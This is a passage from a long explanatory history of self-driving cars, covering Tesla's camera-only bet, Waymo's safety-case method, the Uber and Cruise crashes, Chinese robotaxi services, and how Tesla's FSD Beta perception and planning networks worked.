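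On these figures a car would pay for itself in about 15 months, and Musk told consumers it was "financially insane" to buy anything but a Tesla. Asked about some of the figures, he said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." If the estimate was sound, it is hard to see why Tesla would sell the car for anything near its existing price, although it did plan to take back leased Model 3s for the network. Green Car Reports wrote that a ride might cost as little as 18 cents a mile. At that fare, a car would have to carry passengers about 167,000 miles a year to take in $30,000, before any expenses, so 18 cents makes more sense as the cost of running the car.

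Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. It carried its first Robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

### The case for cameras alone

The timetable depended on cars that Tesla had already sold, and none of them had lidar. Musk told the investors that lidar was "a fool's errand", that anyone relying on it was doomed, and that the other companies would all drop it. He said he had nothing against the technology itself and had led a project at SpaceX, his rocket company, to develop a lidar for docking with the space station.

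Karpathy argued more carefully, pointing out that the investors had driven to the event and "you were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". People judge distance by comparing what their two eyes see, noticing how a scene shifts as they move, and using cues such as size and perspective. Software can do similar things with video. Tesla had reconstructed a street in three dimensions from six seconds of footage, and had used radar measurements as the correct answers when training a network to estimate the distance of vehicles.

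Human drivers show that vision can be enough to drive at a human standard, but not that a particular set of cameras and a particular network can match them. The cameras in HW3 cars had a resolution of only 1.2 megapixels each, and nobody has built a car computer that understands a scene as flexibly as a brain does. Tesla had also promised that its cars would be much safer than human drivers, and human senses might not be enough for that.

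Another advantage of lidar is that it measures distance without having to recognise anything. Brad Templeton, a commentator who once worked on Google's cars, argued that it will detect a truck across the road even if the software cannot identify it. A lidar would very probably have detected the trailer that Tesla's camera system missed at Williston.

Karpathy's other main point was that people design roads to be navigated by sight. Only a camera can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A few lidar points may not distinguish a plastic bag from a tyre, and they won't show that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. This is a good argument for cameras, which is why Waymo's cars have them too. To justify leaving lidar out, Tesla also had to show that lidar added too little to be worth including. Musk said it was "worthless" once a company had solved vision. Karpathy called it a crutch that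 produces quick demonstrations and a false sense of progress. Neither presented a test of the same car with and without lidar.

Tesla's cost argument was stronger, at least for Tesla. Suppose, for illustration, that lidar and its related parts add $10,000 to a $38,000 car. The price would rise by about a quarter, and most buyers would be paying for a function that did not yet exist. The same $10,000 comes to a cent a mile if the car works as a taxi for a million miles. A taxi operator can therefore afford sensors that would make a mass-market car too expensive, but Tesla needed its sensors on every car it sold so that it could collect data. Fortune had noted in 2016 that analysts expected lidar to get cheaper.

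In April 2021 Musk added a technical objection to combining sensors. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked on Twitter, and answered that vision was much more precise. Tesla had faced a similar problem at Williston, where the emergency braking generally needed both sensors to agree. But engineers can rely more on radar in fog and more on cameras at a traffic light, and have the car slow down when the two disagree. A car that has only cameras may get no such warning when they are wrong.

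In October 2016 Tesla itself praised radar for working on "a redundant wavelength" and for detecting things through heavy rain, fog and dust. In February 2018, when Musk called lidar a crutch, he still planned to combine cameras with advanced radar.

### Removing radar and ultrasonics

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America in May 2021. It announced the removal of the ultrasonic sensors in October 2022. The outward-facing equipment had changed as follows:

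| Cars built from | Cameras | Forward radar | Ultrasonic sensors | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2014 | 1 | Yes | 12 | Mobileye EyeQ3 |
| October 2016 | 8 | Yes | 12 | Nvidia |
| April 2019 | 8 | Yes | 12 | HW3 |
| May 2021 (Model 3 and Y, North America) | 8 | No | 12 | HW3 |
| Late 2022 onwards (HW3 cars) | 8 | No | No | HW3 |

Karpathy said the camera-only system beat the old combination of cameras and radar on both precision and recall, which means it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real objects. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that Tesla's justification for dropping radar made sense. But Tesla was comparing the new system with its own earlier one, not with a car that had lidar or better radar. Radar had also helped to produce the labels from which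 the new network learned to judge distance.

Outside tests gave some support to Tesla's decision to remove radar. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-research body, withdrew or planned to withdraw safety endorsements from the Model 3 when Tesla made the change, then restored them after testing the cars. These tests covered emergency braking and similar features, not driving without a human. The evidence against the change is mostly testimony. Former employees told The Washington Post in 2023 that Musk had overruled engineers who warned him about obscured cameras. The newspaper also reported a rise in crashes and near misses after the removal.

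Tesla removed the ultrasonic sensors before it had the software to replace them with cameras. New cars therefore arrived without the functions that warned of nearby obstacles, parked the car or brought it to its owner. Tesla introduced camera-based versions of these functions during 2023 and 2024.

### Waymo's answer in 2026

In August 2026, Waymo argued the opposite in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. It called a combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable because each detects things the others miss. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that better AI could not make up for what the sensors failed to detect. He said visibility was far worse when Waymo removed one or more types of sensor while training its models.

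That is the sort of experiment needed to test the argument, but Waymo did not publish figures for it. Waymo's mileage proves that cars with all three sensors can work without a driver, but not that they need all three, because Waymo has not run a driverless service without lidar. Tesla's driverless taxis have since shown that a car with cameras alone can carry passengers with no human on board to correct it, but that does not establish how safely it does so. Axios added that Waymo had a commercial interest in standards that favoured its long head start.

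Waymo also doubted that Tesla's supervised miles could lead to full autonomy. It called trying to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system "a false summit", because people who supervise a car may compensate for its problems without noticing. The concern is reasonable, since a driver who edges away from a truck before the software has to react may prevent an error that Tesla would have wanted to record. But after years of supervised driving, Tesla did remove the human from some of its taxis, so the approach did not rule out driverless operation.

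The companies also disagreed about maps. Waymo uses high-definition (HD) maps, detailed records of lanes, kerbs and signals that the car compares with what it senses. Waymo treats the map as one more input and finds it most useful in poor visibility and at complicated junctions. The car's sensors still have to detect a temporary stop sign or a new diversion. Tesla's cars use maps too, and Bannon and colleagues listed them among HW3's inputs, but Musk objected in 2019 to relying on HD maps because he thought doing so would eventually slow a company down.

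Musk's reasoning applies better to a car sold to drive anywhere than to a taxi that works in one city. No company can keep a perfect map of every road, but a taxi operator can map one city's streets and check them every day. Musk did not make that distinction at Autonomy Day, where he said, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." Tesla still kept its own taxis inside geofences when it later removed their safety monitors.

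## How rivals took the driver out, 2017–2024

Waymo began with the kind of geofence that Musk dismissed. In mid-October 2017 it started running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. An employee still rode in the back, as Mahoney reported in *Waymo begins autonomous testing without 'safety driver'* (2017). The company had made one earlier trip without a driver, in Austin in 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office in a prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

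When Waymo (2017) announced the Phoenix tests, it said it would invite members of the public to take trips in the cars "over the next few months". A few hundred selected customers began riding without a safety driver only in the summer of 2019, and they had agreed not to talk about it, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona in early 2020, and that 5 to 10% of them were driverless. That is between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week.

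On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public (Waymo, 2020), in an area that Carscoops put at 50 square miles. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for that year.

By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads under software control, but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless. The driverless total passed a million in January 2023, with no reported injuries, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By November 2024 the company was providing more than 100,000 paid trips a week, Wessling reported in *Waymo robotaxi service opens to public in Los Angeles* (2024).

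Waymo went through similar stages in each city:

| Stage | Phoenix area | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First driverless tests or staff rides | October 2017 | March 2022 | February 2023 |
| Open to anyone with the app | October 2020 | June 2024 | November 2024 |
| Time between the two | 36 months | 27 months | 21 months |

The shorter times suggest that much of what Waymo learned in one city carried over to the next. They also depended on regulators, because California required permits. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until the state's Public Utilities Commission gave its approval in August 2023. More than 100,000 people were on the waiting list at the time, according to Waymo (2023).

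### How Waymo decided a car was ready

Waymo could not have proved its cars safe just by driving them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had estimated in 2016 that such proof would take hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps billions. Waymo had driven 3.5 million when it took the driver out in Phoenix, so it had to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

In a new area, Waymo employees first drive the cars by hand to record sensor data for its HD map. The software then drives while a trained operator watches. Suppose the operator brakes because the car seems slow to yield to a cyclist. Engineers load the recording into a simulator, let the software keep control from the moment the operator took over, and model what the cyclist would have done. If the simulated car stops in time, the operator did not need to brake. If it hits the cyclist, the engineers estimate how bad the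 injury would be and add a collision to the car's predicted crash rate.

This is a better measure than a raw count of interventions, but it depends on the model of the cyclist. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that predictions of how people would react are fairly uncertain.

Waymo also runs new software through recordings of old drives. In 2017 it was simulating more than 10 million miles a day, nearly three times what its cars had driven on public roads in eight years. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, so Waymo checks it against real cars on a test track, for example by comparing how they brake. In other tests, Waymo puts the software through thousands of emergencies caused by other road users. It compares the results with a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average driver.

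The company brings all this together in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explained how Waymo constructs one. The aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", since no driving is free of risk. Engineers look for three kinds of hazard:

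- **Architectural:** hazards built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- **Behavioural:** hazards in how it drives, such as passing too close to people.
- **Operational:** hazards of running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car.

For each kind they set acceptance criteria, which define how much remaining risk is tolerable, and measurable targets for meeting them.

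Waymo published its twelve criteria only in 2025, but said it had used them internally in much the same form for some time. One criterion compares the predicted crash rate at each level of severity with a human rate adjusted for local conditions. Another covers how often a car would stop improperly or get stranded. Others deal with traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity and unresolved software bugs. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a board of executives decides.

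The board can also approve a release with limits. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage and allowing more driving in one city than another. A company that owns its taxis can also withdraw them the same day, so a method like Waymo's would be harder for Tesla to apply to private cars.

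Waymo disclosed in the paper what it measures but not what score a car has to reach. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, later audited the safety-case programme, according to CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025). It examined whether Waymo's procedures were sound and whether staff followed them, which is not the same as testing the cars. *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide how much evidence is enough. Waymo's executives had to use judgement, and the best check on that judgement is how often the cars crashed afterwards.

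### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber was also testing self-driving cars in the Phoenix area, with far less preparation. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

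The car had lidar, radar and a camera, and it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. At about 43 miles an hour, it was then some 350 feet away. But Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 75 feet away.

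Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because it was worried about false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was the only remaining safeguard and, according to Fortune (2019), was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

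The crash shows that good sensors are not enough, since the car detected Herzberg in time but its software failed to make sense of what it had detected. It also supports what Google had learned from its commuting volunteers, because this operator was paid to watch the road and still looked away. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

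Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the fault was fixable, and a test with a dummy crossing outside a crosswalk would probably have exposed it. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

### Cruise and the second movement

Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, chose to start in San Francisco, where the traffic is much harder than in the Phoenix suburbs. It said other drivers there ran stop signs 46 times as often as in suburban areas. It gave its first driverless ride in November 2021 and announced its millionth driverless mile on 22 February 2023, weeks after Waymo reached the same figure, according to Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). That August, California allowed both companies to charge for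 rides across the city at any hour, according to SFist's *Waymo opens up SF service to anyone* (2024), but neither the permits nor the mileage showed which company was safer.

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

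The software had lost track of her and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a minor collision of that kind. This is usually the right thing for a Level 4 car to do when something goes wrong, but here it made her injuries worse. An attentive driver would have known the impact was serious and stayed put.

In its first reports to NHTSA and its first statements to journalists, Cruise described the collision and the stop but not the dragging that followed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended at the stop, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Staff did not tell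 the officials about the dragging because they expected them to see it in the video.

The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report.

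A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise could change its software within weeks. If Cruise had given regulators a full account on the first day, it might well have kept operating on a smaller scale. Regulators rely on companies to describe most crashes, so once they stopped believing Cruise, they had little basis for letting it continue.

### Carmakers stop paying

Argo AI failed for lack of money rather than because of a crash. Veterans of Google's and Uber's programmes founded it in 2016, and Ford and later Volkswagen financed it. In May 2022 Argo took the safety drivers out of some cars in Miami and Austin, with employees as passengers. It closed five months later when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

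Ford had expected to have a Level 4 vehicle in service by 2021. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, now said that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. The company moved its spending to driver assistance.

General Motors reached a similar decision on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It said expanding a robotaxi business would take too much additional time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and it moved the work to the driver-assistance systems in its own cars. Cruise had lost a year of service because of the crash, but money might have become a problem anyway, because a taxi company has to pay for cars, depots, cleaning and remote staff in every city before fares can cover them.

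Waymo had the same expenses but a richer owner, Alphabet, which led a $5.6 billion funding round for it in October 2024. Waymo survived partly because of its finances, so its survival is not purely proof of better engineering. Ford and General Motors, meanwhile, had both ended up closer to Tesla's business, selling systems that need a driver.

### Beijing, Wuhan and Guangzhou

The two leading Chinese services were Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, and Pony.ai, a start-up with offices in China and California. Chinese cities let companies remove the driver in stages. In November 2021 Beijing let both companies charge for rides in a suburban district with a safety driver at the wheel. In April 2022 it allowed them to leave the driver's seat empty if an employee sat beside it. Companies often called this arrangement driverless, although the employee could still stop the car.

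In April 2022 Pony.ai won a licence to run 100 cars as taxis in part of Guangzhou, at first with safety drivers. That August Baidu obtained China's first permits to charge for rides with no staff on board, in Wuhan and Chongqing. It started with five cars in each city, in limited districts and in daytime. During 2023 Beijing allowed both companies to charge for rides with no staff on board.

In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont, California, with no other vehicle involved. The state suspended the company's driverless testing permit, and Pony.ai recalled three cars to correct their software.

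Baidu reported 988,000 Apollo Go rides in the third quarter of 2024, or about 76,000 a week. That was not far below Waymo's 100,000, but Waymo counted only paid trips, and some of Baidu's cars still carried staff. The Chinese companies showed that Waymo's general method of mapping districts, using several kinds of sensor and gradually removing staff worked in very different traffic. They published much less than Waymo about their crashes, so it is hard to judge how safely it worked.

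### "No competitor at all"

Companies building driverless taxis did not think Tesla was close to having one. In 2017 Scott Miller, who was in charge of integrating self-driving technology at General Motors, told reporters that Tesla's cars lacked the hardware for Level 5, despite Musk's claims. He thought they needed lidar and more backup systems.

In January 2021, three months after Waymo's Phoenix service opened to the public, the company's chief executive, John Krafcik, told the German business magazine Manager Magazin, "For us, Tesla is not a competitor at all" (quoted in Shalvey, 2021, *Waymo's CEO says Tesla is 'no competitor at all'*). He said Tesla was developing "a really good driver assistance system". He considered it a misconception that a company could keep improving such a system until one day it could "magically jump" to full autonomy, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla's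 Autopilot Won't Achieve Full Autonomy, Waymo CEO Says*.

Krafcik had two main reasons. The first was Google's early conclusion that handing control back and forth was unsafe. The second was that Waymo's sensors, he said, were far more accurate and robust than those on other manufacturers' cars, as CarBuzz's *Tesla Will Never Make A Self-Driving Car* reported. Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla had better AI hardware and software than Waymo, according to Torque News' *Elon Musk Says Tesla Has Better AI Hardware & Software*.

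Krafcik's remark was a fair description of the two products in 2021, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers in cars without drivers and no Tesla could do that. It was too strong as a prediction, given Tesla's later driverless taxis.

Krafcik also overstated the difference between the two routes. Waymo's software had spent years under human supervision too, and the company had learned much from the times people took over. But Waymo's supervisors were trained employees working in a small, mapped area, in cars with backup steering and brakes, and Waymo had a procedure for deciding when the cars could drive without them. Tesla had begun testing its system for city streets with selected customers in October 2020, the month Waymo opened its Phoenix service.

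## Full Self-Driving Beta and how it worked, 2020–2022

Tesla sent those customers FSD Beta, the forerunner of FSD (Supervised). It was designed to drive on city streets, which Autopilot's first manual had ruled out, though the driver had to watch throughout. In *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*, Elluswamy (2022) told a computer-vision conference that the software could stop at traffic lights and stop signs, give way to crossing traffic, turn left and right with or without a green arrow, and go around parked cars.

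Most of the first testers worked for Tesla. On 9 March 2021 the software was in 824 cars, and employees had 753 of them, according to records from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2021). Participants had driven just over 153,000 miles with it in five months, or about 186 miles per car. Four days later Musk said that about 2,000 owners had it, that Tesla had taken it away from some who did not watch the road, and that there had been no accidents, International Business Times reported. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so the lack of accidents over such a short distance was weak evidence that the software was safe.

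In autumn 2021 Tesla began offering the beta to owners who let the company score their driving on habits such as hard braking and following too closely. Those with the highest scores got it first. The number of users grew from 2,000 to 160,000 in the year to September 2022 (McLellan, 2022, *Tesla AI Day 2022*). In November 2022 Tesla opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought Full Self-Driving, which by then cost $15,000.

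The early versions made frequent and sometimes alarming mistakes. *Tesla: "Full self-driving beta" isn't designed for full self-driving* (2021) described an owner's drone video in which his car steers towards a parked car until he grabs the wheel. Around the start of 2022 Brad Templeton, a commentator who had worked on Google's cars, gave the software an F in *I get and review Tesla FSD* because it made several serious mistakes in about 30 miles. He found that the next version, 10.9, handled some of the same places better, and suspected that Tesla had seen his video. By September 2022 a long-time tester was telling Teslarati that the main problem left in version 10.69.2 was its choice of lane. These are individual drivers' impressions, and Tesla did not publish figures for how often people had to take over.

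### What Tesla told California

Tesla was much more cautious with the DMV than Musk was in public. In November 2020 it wrote that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather, hidden areas or large junctions without signals, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December it added that the final release of the feature, called City Streets, would still be Level 2. "We do not expect significant enhancements" that would make the system responsible for all the driving, it wrote, as quoted by The Deep Dive. In an interview the same month, Musk said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reported.

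The two statements could both have been sincere if Tesla had been planning a separate, more capable product. But when DMV officials asked Tesla engineer CJ Moore about Musk's forecast in March 2021, they recorded him as saying that it "does not match engineering reality". Tesla said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and that moving to a higher level of automation would require about one or two million miles per driver interaction. Templeton's test drive suggests that a year later the software was still short of that by a factor of tens of thousands.

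Tesla had a reason to stress the system's limits, because California requires permits for cars at Level 3 and above, while a Level 2 system could go to customers without one. In addition to considering Tesla's account, DMV officials saw a demonstration in November 2020 and concluded that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own", according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*.

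### From eight images to one view

Tesla's engineers explained the software at two recruiting events called AI Day, in August 2021 and September 2022. They gave far more technical detail than most rivals did, but Tesla chose the examples and seldom reported error rates.

The oldest part of the design was a network that many tasks shared. In a talk transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*, Karpathy said that when he joined in 2017, the cars mostly had to stay in one highway lane, and the software analysed each camera image separately. The network's trunk turned an image into features, or numerical descriptions of its contents. Some features captured fine detail and others the layout of the whole scene. Combining them helped in doubtful cases, since a small blurred patch is more likely to be a car if it lies where the road meets the horizon.

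Separate branches, or heads, then used these features to find cars, traffic lights, kerbs and lane lines. Tesla called the design a HydraNet. The car had to run the computationally intensive trunk only once for all the tasks, and engineers could retrain the traffic-light head without retesting the others.

This worked on highways but failed when Tesla tried to make cars drive themselves across car parks to their owners. The software had to convert a kerb in each flat image into a position on the ground, then combine the results from all the cameras. Small errors in an image become large ones at a distance. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, with pixels that each cover 0.04 degrees, an error of one pixel misplaces a kerb 10 metres away by only 5 centimetres, but one 50 metres away by 1.2 metres and one 100 metres away by 5 metres. A slight slope in the road causes similar errors. Large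 vehicles were also a problem, because one could stretch across five cameras without any of them capturing all of it.

Tesla fed all eight images into one network and trained it to produce a single three-dimensional view, which the company called "vector space" and engineers could display from above. The network started with an empty grid of the area around the car. For each cell, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, compared the cell's position with features from every image and gave the most weight to the most relevant image patches. It learned these weights from examples, so it could allow for a hill, or use a different part of the picture when a van blocked the obvious one.

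The network still treated each moment separately, so it lost track of a car that passed behind a lorry. Tesla gave it two kinds of memory. One stored features every 27 milliseconds, which helped the network track hidden vehicles and estimate speeds. The other stored features each time the car had travelled a certain distance. Without it, the network might lose, during a long wait at a red light, the arrow painted 50 metres back that marked the lane as turn-only. Karpathy showed that speed estimates from video closely matched those from radar, which Tesla was then removing.

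### Unnamed obstacles and unpainted lanes

Karpathy left Tesla in July 2022. By then his colleagues were adding a network to detect obstacles that the software could not identify. Elluswamy gave the example of a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The network for moving objects recognised it as a truck while it was moving, but stopped classifying it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. A Tesla might then have driven into it.

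Tesla's occupancy network detects objects without having to identify them. It divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and estimates the probability that something fills each one. It also estimates how the contents of each block are moving, because otherwise the car would brake for space that a vehicle ahead is about to leave. In one of Tesla's examples, the front half of a long articulated bus pulls away from the kerb. The network first marks only that half as moving, then the whole bus. It also tracks the bend in the middle, which a system that draws a box around each vehicle would have trouble representing.

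The network took less than 10 milliseconds to run. It could also show which areas were hidden and what was blocking the view, so the car could creep forward until it could see a crossing road clearly. Testers began receiving these improvements with version 10.69 in August 2022, according to Tesmanian's *Tesla found a solution to general obstacle detection*.

Tesla used a different method for lanes. Labelling each pixel as lane or not lane works well on a highway, but a junction may have no paint to label, and its lanes split, merge and cross. Tesla's lane network instead describes the junction one point at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence one word at a time. It first picks a rough area where a lane probably starts, then an exact point within it. It marks that point as a start, finds the next one, and labels it as a continuation, a fork, a merge or an end. It also fits a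 curve between the points. An ordinary navigation map helps, but the car does not need an HD map. The most detailed account, *2022 AI Day* (2022) by the Chinese car-technology site 42HOW, gives the network's running time as 9.6 milliseconds.

Elluswamy (2023), in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, explained why Tesla did not predict all the points at once. If a wide strip of road is 60% likely to be one lane and 40% likely to be two, a network that averages the possibilities may draw a blurred lane and a half, which is useless for driving. A network that builds its answer step by step has to choose either one lane or two.

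### Searching for a path

The planner took this description of the scene and looked for a path that was safe, comfortable and quick. Elluswamy named two difficulties in 2021. First, good plans may have bad ones between them. A car can merge ahead of another vehicle or behind it, but a path between those two would hit it. Second, a plan covers the next 10 to 15 seconds and has to specify position, speed and acceleration throughout. Software that tries separate options can compare merging ahead with merging behind, but it is too slow to test every small variation. Software that improves one plan by small adjustments handles the variations quickly, but if it starts with merging ahead, it may never reach the better option of merging behind.

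Tesla's planner first ran a rough search to choose the manoeuvre and mark out a corridor of free space, then made small adjustments to smooth the path within it. The search could try 2,500 options in 1.5 milliseconds, according to 42HOW's *New in-depth analysis of Tesla's autonomous driving planning domain* (2021). In Tesla's example, a car needs to move across two lanes before a left turn. It could change lanes early and brake harshly, or speed past the traffic and risk missing the turn. The planner scores each option and picks a better compromise.

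Other drivers react to what the car does, so Tesla ran the same planner for them. Elluswamy said a car that planned only for itself would be too timid to be practical. In one case, on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, the software worked out two possible plans for an oncoming driver, one that gave way and one that did not. The other car was moving fast, so the Tesla began to pull over. When the other driver slowed and gave way, the Tesla went ahead.

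Planning a path through city junctions took a lot of computation. A left turn could involve more than 20 road users and over 100 combinations of who goes first. At about 10 milliseconds per combination, the planner would have needed more than a second, but Tesla allowed it 50 milliseconds. In 2022 Tesla added a network that could propose a path in a tenth of a millisecond. Tesla trained it on human driving and on solutions that slower software had computed in advance. The planner built a tree of possible paths, branching wherever the car would have to go before or after another road user, and dropped poor branches early. *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023) lists the main criteria for judging paths as collisions, comfort, the likelihood that a human would intervene, and resemblance to human driving.

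### Labels from many passing cars

The networks that described the scene needed training examples labelled in three dimensions. Tesla employed more than 1,000 people to label its data. At first they drew outlines on single images. Later they labelled each object once in a three-dimensional reconstruction, and software copied the label into every camera's view, according to Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving*. But Tesla wanted millions of labelled clips, which was still too many for people to label.

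The automatic method began with up to a minute of video and movement data from a customer's or engineer's car. Large networks in Tesla's data centre marked the road, lanes and objects in the images. Other software then estimated the height and type of the ground at millions of points, checked each point against all the camera images, and adjusted the estimates until they agreed with the images.

A single car records only the road along its route, so Tesla combined clips from different cars that had passed through the same place, lining them up by features such as road edges and lane lines. Elluswamy showed a junction that Tesla had reconstructed from 16 trips, including areas that some of the cars had never reached. The method can supply lane positions for a car whose view was poor because of rain or traffic. Elluswamy said Tesla used the reconstructions to label clips and did not maintain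 them as HD maps.

The software could also use later footage, for example to work out a vehicle's speed. It had already done this to label cars that were about to cut in. If a pedestrian walked behind a van and came out on the other side, the software could link the two sightings and mark where she probably was in between.

Tesla used this method after a truck dropped snow in front of one of its cars and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. Customers' cars sent in similar clips, and the software labelled 10,000 of them within a week, a job Tesla said would have taken people several months. In 2022 Tesla said that its newest system could label 10,000 trips in 12 hours, replacing 5 million hours of human work. That claim is harder to credit, because it implies 500 hours of human work per trip, while 42HOW reported that a person could label a new trip in several hours, at least where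 Tesla had already reconstructed the road.

Tesla used simulation for scenes that were too rare to collect or too crowded to label, such as a couple and their dog running along a highway. A simulator produces exact labels because it stores the position of everything in the scene.

### One left turn through the whole system

In this example, a Tesla is about to turn left at a junction without a green arrow. A woman is walking her dog across the street the car is turning into, and an oncoming van is 80 metres away. The example is based on one that Tesla showed in 2022, but the van replaces a car that approached from the right. The distances and times are illustrative.

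1. **Detection.** The shared network extracts features from the eight images, and its heads find the woman, the van and the traffic light.
2. **A single view.** The network combines the cameras and places the van 80 metres ahead and the woman on the crossing to the left.
3. **Memory.** A cyclist briefly hides the woman, but the network keeps her in the scene. From successive images it estimates the van's speed at 45 miles an hour, so the van will arrive in about four seconds.
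4. **Occupancy.** The network marks the space that the dog fills, even if no head has identified it as a dog.
5. **Lanes.** The lane network traces a curve from the turning lane into the street on the left, where there is no paint to follow.
6. **Planning.** The car needs 3.5 seconds to turn across the van's path. If it goes at once, it clears the van by half a second but cuts in front of the woman. If it waits one second for her, the van has to brake. If it waits for both, everyone is safe and the passengers lose a few seconds. The planner chooses to wait for both.
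7. **Control.** The car holds its position, and the software keeps repeating the process. If the van slows to turn off the road, the car may go sooner.

The planner has 50 milliseconds to finish, during which the van travels about a metre.

### Why Tesla replaced this design

If the network overestimates the van's distance by 15% and underestimates its speed by 15%, the van will appear to the planner to be 5.4 seconds away instead of four. Waiting one second for the woman and then turning would take 4.5 seconds, so that plan appears to leave a gap of almost a second. The planner may choose it, and the car would then turn in front of the van. The planner's calculation is correct, but it relies on the network's summary of the scene and has no access to the camera images, which may have contained signs of the van's true speed that the network discarded.

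The software could also misinterpret what it detected. In one case it mistook a car parked near a junction for one waiting to cross, so the planner might have waited for a vehicle that was not going to move. Tesla trained the network on 13,900 similar videos to correct this. Occupancy also had limits. Elluswamy pointed out that smoke and flying paper take up space but a car can drive through them. Engineers could add a category for each such problem, but they would always need more.

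Hand-written code was another weakness. Karpathy's team had first tried to join the camera views with ordinary programming, and found the code extremely hard to tune. Planning code was also hard to tune. In a simulated car park, a search that used only the straight-line distance to the parking space had to examine 400,000 possibilities. When engineers added a route to follow, the number fell to 22,000. With a trained neural network to guide the search, it fell to 288. Elluswamy said engineers could keep writing better rules, but that a rule for avoiding a traffic cone might work for only one cone. He doubted that the existing methods would extend easily to the less orderly traffic of the place where he grew up. Some rules were simply bad choices, such as one that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla removed it in a 2022 recall.

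Tesla also had to maintain two sets of driving software. When an FSD Beta car joined a highway, it switched to the older Autopilot system, which perceived the road and planned differently, so improvements to merging in the city did not carry over to the highway. Tesla did not combine the two systems for most customers until 2023.

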